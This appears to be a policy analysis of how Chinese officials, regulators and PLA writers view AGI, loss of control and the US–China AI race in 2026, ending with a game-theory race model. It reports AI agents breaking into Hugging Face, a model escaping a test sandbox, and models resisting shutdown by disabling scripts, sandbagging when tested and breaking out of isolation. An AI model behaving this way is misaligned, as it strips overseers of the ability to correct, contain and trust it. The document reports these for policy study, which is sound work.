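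The coverage became more sober after OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports in late August. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a technical account with hardly any nationalism and asked how to stop groups of agents from amplifying risks by working together. It also interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who advised using AI to fight AI and treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Neither article proposed new policy. ChinaTalk concludes that Beijing expects such threats to reach China eventually but does not yet consider them urgent.

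Two official acts that look like responses to the break-in may not have been prompted by it. Xi told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that AI should "always remain under human control", three days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The internet regulator's new AI safety framework, published on 14 September, lists loss of control as a core risk, but it is the third version, and the first two also came out in earlier Septembers. The first version, in 2024, had already covered AI that copies itself and seeks power, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

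The break-in may still have influenced the details. Zheng (2026) writes in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the state-owned business outlet Yicai, that the new framework covers models that break out of isolation or deceive their testers. That is close to what OpenAI's agents did. But engineers had seen smaller examples of both for years, and had just seen another from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

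### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. He wanted China to cooperate. He also warned of "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China pulled ahead, and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips.

Chinese state media and the foreign ministry responded to the second part. The next day, a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *China Daily* described the American executives' proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared them to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human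 control*). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

The dispute began before Amodei's essay, when three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies on 8 September of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was normal practice, that American companies also distilled Chinese models, and that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony". National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the statement, which threatened countermeasures but left open the possibility of talks between the governments.

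David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. This goes further than Guo's answer, which called for open and inclusive AI development but did not address its pace. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security conference the same week that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The foreign ministry's irritation is understandable. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to the chips used for frontier AI.

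Unofficial commentators disagreed more openly. Huxiu's *AGI的胆小者游戏* (2026) guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI were short of revenue and wanted a treaty to excuse them from spending more. It compared AI investment to a game of chicken and told Chinese developers to weld the accelerator down. Zheng found it very odd that companies issuing such warnings kept building more capable models, but he accepted that the July break-in had turned loss of control from an abstract worry into something people could observe and test. He recommended that the two countries warn each other of serious incidents.

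### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to the overseas data centres they had come to rely on. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, less than 1% of what Liang says he would need for a model of the largest size. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed. The department also required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand,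 Indonesia and Brazil, and formally repealed the January 2025 rule, which it had never enforced.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. When markets opened the next day, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

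Neither ministry mentioned AGI in these replies. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic pressure and infighting between departments in Washington. So at least one state newspaper was willing to print an explanation based on American domestic politics rather than a race to superintelligence.

### Capability or hostility?

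The two explanations are easiest to test against events that involve only one of the causes. AlphaGo and ChatGPT demonstrated AI's abilities without being attacks on China. The leadership first asked for a national AI strategy in 2017, after AlphaGo, and for general AI in 2023, after ChatGPT. The chip rules were hostile acts that revealed nothing new about what AI could do. Beijing responded with mineral controls, lawsuits, procurement rules and heavy funding for domestic chips. After more than three years of chip controls, the 2026 Five-Year Plan still put far more weight on chips than on AGI, which would be odd if the controls had convinced Beijing that AGI mattered most.

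Chinese leaders already saw AI as strategically important before the controls. The State Council's 2017 plan, issued five years before the first of them, called AI "a new focus of international competition."

The July break-in does not fit the capability explanation well. It was a striking demonstration of capability, and nobody intended it as a hostile act, yet it led to little more than some thoughtful newspaper articles and perhaps a few lines in a document that was already due. The government may need more time to react. The Politburo took five months to respond to ChatGPT, and by mid-November only four had passed since the break-in. Officials may also have treated the incident as a security problem, without revising their view of AGI, because the agents showed skill at hacking, which China already has agencies to deal with.

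Mythos doesn't show whether American ability or American hostility has more effect on Beijing's view of AGI, because it was both a leap in ability and an act of exclusion. Future events may be just as hard to interpret, since American companies now tend to withhold their most dangerous models from China. So far, displays of ability seem to have done more to change what Chinese leaders think AI can do, while hostility seems to have mostly changed whom they are willing to depend on. The November rule will test this, because it directly threatens frontier training and came with no new display of ability. If Beijing responds by ordering companies to pool their chips for a few very large models, rather than with more mineral controls and more subsidies for Huawei and SMIC, then hostility has more effect on its view of AGI than the record so far suggests.

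## Do Chinese officials fear losing control of advanced AI?

Chinese officials were talking about AI escaping human control well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects about a dozen similar statements. MIRI, an American research group, wants governments to coordinate on AI and chose statements that suggest Beijing is willing to do so. It is hard to tell from these statements what the speakers mean by control, or whether Beijing would give up anything to keep it.

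### Two meanings of control

Li Qiang, a military law scholar, found in December 2025 that Chinese writers had no settled definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) for AI. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), he proposed that an AI system is out of control when it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first criterion is very broad, since it would cover a chatbot that gets a sum wrong. The second is closer to what English-speaking researchers worry about.

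Li also counts it as *shikong* ("loss of control") when terrorists learn from an AI how to make chemical or nuclear weapons. English writers would usually call that misuse, because the AI is doing what its user wants. So a Chinese document that repeatedly mentions *shikong* may be less about rogue AI than a translation suggests.

The word "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) causes more confusion. Officials use it constantly, usually in the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". The Party censors chatbots, so the word also covers whether a model obeys Chinese law and keeps to official values. This affects what Chinese laboratories measure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic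 laws, policies and values, according to a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI.

Evidence that Beijing wants politically obedient chatbots is not evidence that it fears losing control of advanced AI. A chatbot that never departs from the official line on Taiwan might still disable its own shutdown script. Censoring a model and keeping it under human control do overlap, because both require engineers to make it follow instructions reliably.

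### What Xi and Ding have said

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance there since the event began in 2018, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). He said countries should encourage open source and innovation, keep AI "secure and controllable", protect the diversity of civilizations, and build global governance in which the United Nations plays an important part.

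In his second point, on loss of control, Xi called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph he told countries not to stretch the concept of national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about US restrictions. At the end of the speech he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control.

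This closing passage is the best evidence of concern in the speech, because Xi tied the need for safeguards to the pace of progress. But he never suggested slowing down. The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), also uses a horse metaphor, in which Xi wants the horse to run both fast and steadily. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but he asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think.

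Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had been blunter than Xi at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, warning that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding has also said that China will not engage in unrestrained international competition over AI. His words carry some weight because he heads the Central Science and Technology Commission and was making a promise about China's own conduct, whereas Xi was mostly addressing everyone. The promise is too vague to test, though. Beijing's slow approval of Nvidia chips is consistent with it, but Beijing had other reasons for the delay.

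### The government's safety framework

The most detailed official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration guides the committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

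TC260's description of loss of control has become more concrete with each version. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that independently obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added that such an AI might emerge through a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies growing concern in version 2.0 about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

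Version 3.0, from September 2026, is partly about the present. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters say AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and call for vigilance over whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. They then describe what models have done, according to industry reports:

- Some models refused to shut down when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish a task.
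- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and got into real systems outside.

The document names no company. CNA reported that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had made the last of these points on 1 September, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems. So at least one Chinese regulator publicly treated the problem as real within weeks of the July break-in.

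Rogue AI is still only one of many risks that TC260 lists. Others include false answers, biased data, robots that injure people, emotional dependence on machines and automated cyberattacks. The committee also counts "individual countries" cutting off chips and software through export controls among the risks inherent in the technology, though this is a complaint about Washington and unrelated to how an AI behaves. It calls innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph where it proposes research into common rules for catastrophic risks.

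### What developers have to do

The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. Chinese companies have good reason to take such guidance seriously. But a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule, so regulators can be lenient if they want to.

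Version 2.0's main loss-of-control measure for developers is regular testing. In the Tsinghua glossary, the English wording is that developers "will be required" to test whether a model might get out of control, while the Chinese says only that developers test regularly, with no word for an obligation. In version 3.0, TC260 added an appendix on managing AI agents. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean outlet, the appendix asks companies to give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and withdraw an agent's credentials when it is retired.

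The regulators have gone a little further on agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over decisions. CNA describes these as requirements, but the policy's title, as given in HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), identifies it as "implementation opinions", a form that Chinese agencies generally use to set direction rather than to create offences.

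China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first in the world. For now, China's binding AI rules mostly govern what chatbots may say.

China also still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails, Wang Zhiwei said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang is an official at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration that helped write the new AI safety governance framework, which the regulator's committee had released three days earlier.

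### Who tests for dangerous abilities?

China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, all of whom have publicly expressed alarm about very capable AI. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng told a panel in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The association gives these scientists a platform abroad, but Geopolitechs expected the new World AI Cooperation Organization to replace it as China's main international voice on AI safety.

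More of the technical work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a framework for frontier risks with Concordia AI, separate from the government's similarly named framework. It sets "red lines", which are outcomes developers must never allow, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model is approaching them. These cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory then tested models for these risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with Concordia running the biological and chemical tests. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for patching flaws automatically.

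The need for harder scenarios soon became obvious. In 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two partner institutions gave seven leading models an earlier set of hacking tests. The models managed some simple tasks, but none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant hacking threat, only months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

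CAICT's results for Chinese models are more worrying. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These tests measured misuse, and provide little evidence about whether a model would resist its own developers.

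CAICT was much calmer about loss of control. In the accompanying report, it ranked governance tasks by how severe a harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. It rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, though it still recommended monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia, which tracks 47 frontier models from around the world, has since reported that AI is beginning to improve itself in ways that could produce unexpected behaviour, so the ranking may be out of date.

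### What Zhipu publishes

Zhipu has publicly gone further than the rules require. In November 2026, it and Concordia released the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a set of guidelines for companies that publish model weights. Under the framework, a company should release a model freely if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, release it in stages or to approved users if the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and hold it back if it crosses a red line.

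The guidelines also argue that open models need stricter limits than closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, and a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. A company should therefore judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-funded group could make from it. Tse and colleagues think the most durable defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. However, a user can still give the model the missing information later.

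Zhipu says it released its model GLM-5.3 in stages because of dual-use risks. Approved security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but it describes a real restriction on a product that Zhipu had strong reasons to release quickly.

The guidelines leave loss of control out of their list of risks. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. Publication may not make a model more likely to misbehave, but it must limit what anyone can do afterwards. A developer can switch off a closed model that starts breaking into other people's computers, but nobody can recall an open one, as the guidelines acknowledge. The stop button that Zhang Jun wanted in 2023 would have to exist on every machine with a copy.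 Xi recommended both open source and permanent human control in the same speech, and Chinese policy has not yet reconciled them.

Other developers may be less forthcoming. Moonshot did not reply when Reuters asked about Kimi K3's escape from the British test sandbox in August.

### Is the safety talk cheap?

Sceptics in Washington argue that these warnings serve China's interests. A country that is behind loses little by calling for caution, they say, because a slowdown would mainly hold back the leader. Talk of global rules also makes China look responsible to developing countries and makes American export controls look selfish. The Chinese texts offer some support for this view. Xi put human control and his complaint about national security in the same paragraph, and TC260 lists export controls as a safety risk. When American executives proposed slowing down, the foreign ministry spokesman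 first condemned "fearmongering". The next day he changed his tone and called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), but he was largely repeating Xi's July speech.

The best-known setback that Beijing has accepted is the months-long delay to Chinese chatbots in 2023, when ChatGPT was already far ahead. But companies were waiting for rules that dealt heavily with political content, so the episode mainly shows that Beijing will accept delays to keep political control. The delay to GLM-5.3 is a better example of restraint over dangerous abilities, though the decision was Zhipu's and the model was still released.

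Beijing has been less willing to give itself the power to stop a dangerous project. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed in 2025 giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival. This would first require a comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer, and Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether one is needed. China also has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, although Anthropic has.

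Still, a desire to impress foreigners does not explain everything. If that were the government's only aim, it would have little reason to let a ministry's think tank rank loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, or to let an official admit on state television's news service that testing is inadequate. The rules on agents also apply mainly to Chinese companies, at a time when the AI+ initiative is pressing them to sell as many agents as possible. Most likely, many officials sincerely regard loss of control as a grave but fairly distant danger, which the incidents of 2026 have brought somewhat closer. So far, they have been willing to write documents about it and assign some engineers to work on it. The mandatory standard for agents will be a harder test, because regulators may have to block products that the rest of the government wants on the market.

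## What does the Chinese military expect from AGI?

Civilian agencies issue China's safety rules for AI, but its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If China's leaders wanted AGI more for power than for growth, the PLA would probably be among the first to ask for it, so its officers' writings are a useful check on the civilian evidence.

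### Intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. In the first, mechanization, the military acquires modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. In the second, informatization, it links them through networks that collect and share data. In the third, intelligentization (智能化), AI helps manage the data, operate weapons and speed up decisions. Theorists expect this third stage to bring what they call intelligentized warfare.

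Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and under the 2021 Five-Year Plan the PLA is to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. But the military has published no authoritative definition of intelligentized warfare. In the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found no official guidance on the concept and judged the vagueness deliberate. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a paper from Taiwan's defence ministry think tank, Chai and Hsieh (2024) thought the PLA might change its basic guideline from winning "informatized" wars to winning "intelligentized" ones.

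In March 2026, a military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, Global Times reported. Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, told the newspaper that the PLA had largely completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization. The spokesman did not mention AGI in any of the four priorities he announced.

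### How AI would change a battle

Most PLA writing on AI is about the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., RAND, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and news media, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The writers of these articles want AI to speed up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so that the PLA can strike before the enemy reacts. According to the American defence research group CNA (2026), Chinese analysts measure their kill chains against American ones and assume that the PLA must be faster. So the PLA does see itself as competing with the United States in AI, but over how fast it can attack.

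In January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, described one way command could change in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Commanders would issue a list of targets in real time instead of assigning a weapon to each one in advance. Software would estimate how much damage each available weapon could do and assign the tasks, much as a ride-hailing app matches passengers with drivers. It would then complete the kill chain by itself.

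Other researchers work on single steps, such as recognizing enemy flight patterns or cleaning up underwater images. Swarms are another large topic. Zeng Haiqing, a major general in the Henan Provincial Military District, wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2024 that swarms of cheap drones, vehicles and underwater craft could divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences.

PLA writers also want to attack the opponent's judgement. Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies found in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020) that these writers expected the battlefield to extend to the "cognitive domain" of national leaders and commanders, meaning what they perceive and believe. Some of the writers in the RAND review worry that an enemy could also deceive the PLA's own AI with fake signals, maps and videos.

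### AGI in *PLA Daily*

One article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), deals with AGI directly and at length. It filled a page of *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. This time there is little doubt about the translation, because the article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note defines as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

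Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They think people overrated cyberweapons at first, but say AGI is different because it would react faster than people, know more and, above all, speed up science and technology. They consider the word *funeng* (赋能), "enable" or "empower", too weak for AGI. The State Council used the same word months later in its AI+ directive to describe what AI would do for the economy.

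Rong and Hu expect AGI to make war more likely. If wars start because states misjudge each other's strength, AGI's better predictions should prevent some of them, but Rong and Hu think leaders who trust those predictions may become overconfident and gamble. They also expect AGI to favour the attacker, which would make striking first the best defence. Each side would know the other had reason to strike first, so both would feel less safe.

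Rong and Hu come close to describing a decisive advantage when they ask whether the weaker side would have any chance to act, or whether simulations could settle a war before it began. They leave these questions open and give as much space to new dangers. They warn that AGI would be unpredictable and opaque, that states that were behind might field immature weapons, and that people might be unable to control a system more intelligent than themselves. They end by telling readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". In an afterword, an editor, Ye Chaoyang, took a more gradual view, writing that whenever people think they have covered 90% of the road to more general AI, they find they have barely passed 10%. None of the three predicts when AGI will arrive.

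The article uses the term "AGI" more loosely than its definition suggests. Rong and Hu also call large language models a representative form of AGI, and they go from discussing AGI to discussing the cheap drones used in recent wars. So some of their predictions are about a future machine with human-level intelligence, and others are about technology that armies already had in 2025.

It is also only one article. Its English translator found no follow-up, and says that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement, command networks and the use of DeepSeek's models. Other articles in the newspaper make bold predictions about AI without relying on AGI. In September 2025 the military author Chai Shan wrote there that air warfare would become "inevitably intelligentized". The Washington Times (2026) called his article an internal report, although the Chinese newspaper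 is on public sale, and quoted a US Air Force think tank's view that the article had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The same applies to Rong and Hu's article, since the Chinese newspaper's editors check articles against Party and military positions, but passing that check does not make an argument policy.

Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or to the risk that AI would escalate a conflict. But most of the scholars Bresnick cites, who wrote between 2020 and 2022, thought new technologies could damage strategic stability, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. The choice of articles could easily explain the difference, though officers may instead have lost interest in these dangers. Bresnick searched for AI together with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability". Wang and colleagues relied largely on engineering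 journals, including *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose authors have little reason to discuss how wars begin.

### Would machines take command decisions?

PLA writers usually expect people and machines to share command. In the writing Iida reviewed, AI and human commanders complement each other, and unmanned weapons do most of the fighting while people withdraw from the front to set strategy and direct campaigns. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued in 2024 that AI models cannot take responsibility, so their users must know the models' limits and settle who is accountable. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the engineering university of China's paramilitary police, lists "human in the loop" among its keywords.

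But Gao Kai and Chen's targeting software would complete the kill chain by itself. The two positions are compatible if a person chooses the targets and the software does the rest, but in a fast battle that person might have only seconds to check a target list.

Rong and Hu argue that AGI loses much of its power to deter if commanders do not let it fire weapons, but that if they do, a machine decides who lives and dies. They cite an experiment in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral starting position, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. Trump and Xi reportedly reached a similar understanding about military decisions in November 2026, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under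 pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

### Obstacles that Chinese experts name

Chinese defence experts are often frank about the PLA's weaknesses. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of them by authors linked to the PLA. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Their main complaints were:

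- **Data.** The military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China had not fought a war for more than four decades, and exercises are a poor substitute for combat data.
- **Sensors.** The vice-chairman of an industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others singled out underwater sensors as weak.
- **Networks.** Drones produce more video than military links can carry, enemies can jam the links, and signals travel poorly under water.
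- **Testing.** Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the PLA lacked common standards for such tests.
- **Trust.** Officers may ignore a recommendation that the system cannot explain, or follow a wrong one too readily.

Almost all of these articles predate ChatGPT, but the RAND review shows that several of the problems persist. Authors in 2024 and 2025 still complained of too little real data, especially for underwater operations and air combat. They proposed adding simulated data and designing algorithms that learn from fewer examples. They also worried about newer problems, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and officers who do not understand AI well enough to use it.

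More capable AI would solve only some of these problems. It could digitize paper records and perhaps learn from fewer examples, but it could not supply combat experience or make a radio signal travel farther underwater. It might also be harder to test and explain. AGI could help engineers design better sensors, as Rong and Hu's argument about science implies, but the PLA would still have to build and install them.

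### What the PLA buys and tests

The PLA mostly buys AI for specific tasks. Earlier CSET research, which Bresnick cites, found it buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition. In the material Wang and colleagues reviewed, army, navy and air force units all reported using AI to manage warehouses. The team found no evidence that the PLA had fielded AI that speeds up its combat decisions or coordinates swarms.

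In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. The drones flew in formation and split up to watch several targets, but the report did not show that the software works against an enemy who jams signals and shoots drones down. The same month, an article in *People's Daily* claimed that AI-based electronic warfare was moving from theory to active deployment, according to a summary by Chinascope, but a newspaper's claim is much weaker evidence than a test.

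The military uses the word "intelligentization" loosely, as its parades and exercises show. Before the parade of September 2025, *People's Daily* gave three examples: unmanned weapons, computer simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring equipment. *Global Times* reported that during the "Justice Mission-2025" exercise at the end of that year, the Eastern Theater Command released a short AI video of unmanned systems fighting in the air, at sea and on land. The newspaper also relayed a naval officer's account of a joint patrol in which a destroyer shared data in real time with air force early-warning aircraft and long-range army weapons. Such data sharing is a real improvement, but it belongs mostly to the second stage, informatization.

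### Does the PLA need AGI?

The public record suggests that the PLA mainly wants narrower systems that it can field soon. Finding targets, sorting signals, planning routes and managing spare parts do not require AGI. Chai and Hsieh expected China to stay behind the United States in military AI in the short term, but to compensate by concentrating on particular areas or combining existing equipment in new ways, which a military can do without waiting for AGI.

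Command is the main exception. Wang and colleagues argue that current AI is better at observing and identifying targets than at deciding what to do, because it lacks a robust model of how the world works. Automating the decisions would probably take a large improvement in AI. The PLA has an unusual reason to want that improvement, since it has long criticized many of its officers for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation, make their own operational decisions or handle surprises. But a machine with enough judgement to make up for a weak officer would also need the Party's trust. The RAND team found no PLA articles on making military AI politically reliable, and suggests that PLA writers may simply assume it will be.

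The lack of public demand for AGI would be stronger evidence that the PLA doesn't want it if the PLA had to build its own models. But civilian companies are already trying to build AGI, and the military could adopt the result, as it has adopted DeepSeek's models. Officers may also discuss AGI in classified journals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little evidence of a state-led Chinese push for AGI in 2025 but, according to Rong and Hu's translator, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector.

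Rong and Hu's fear of a surprise strike could give the PLA a reason to want AGI that has little to do with kill chains. If commanders came to believe an American AGI could disarm China before China could respond, they would have reason to want one first, even if their sensors and data links were not ready for it. Rong and Hu asked the PLA only to study AGI, keep up with it and strengthen oversight.

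## How can each side's beliefs about the other produce a race?

A Chinese commander who feared an American "AGI surprise strike", as Rong and Hu do, would want AGI for protection. American officials who saw the Chinese military trying to build AGI could not verify that its motive was defensive, and would probably speed up their own work. The commander would then have more reason to fear a strike. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack.

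Security dilemmas are worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and cannot judge how strong a rival is. AI makes both difficult. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

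The US government's intentions are also easier to discern than the Chinese government's. American talk of a race comes from open hearings and published documents. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, notes that scholars have to infer China's intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the logic. Two states each choose either to race to AGI or to hold, which means developing AI without putting speed ahead of other goals. Higher numbers are better.

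| What the states do | If AGI gives a decisive advantage | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 8 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 3 for the other |

A state that races alone gets a payoff of only 4 if AGI is not decisive, because it has spent heavily and neglected safety for a lead that its rival can erase.

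Let q be the probability a state assigns to AGI being decisive. If its rival holds, racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q on average and holding is worth 6, so racing is better when q exceeds 1/2. If its rival races, racing is worth 2 and holding is worth 0 × q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3q on average, so racing is better when q exceeds 1/3.

Whatever its rival does, a state should therefore hold if its q is below 1/3 and race if its q is above 1/2. If q is above 1/2 for both states, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both held.

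When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, each state prefers to do what the other does, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. For example, a state with q = 0.4 does better by racing if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above two-thirds, and better by holding if it thinks the chance is lower. An exaggerated intelligence report could start a race between two such states even if both would have preferred to hold.

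The two states may also disagree about AGI. Suppose the United States has q = 0.7 and China has q = 0.2. The United States expects 6.8 from racing alone and 6 if both hold, so it races. China expects 2.4 from holding while the United States races and 2 from racing too, so it holds. This is roughly how the two countries looked in November 2026 to analysts who doubted that Beijing was racing.

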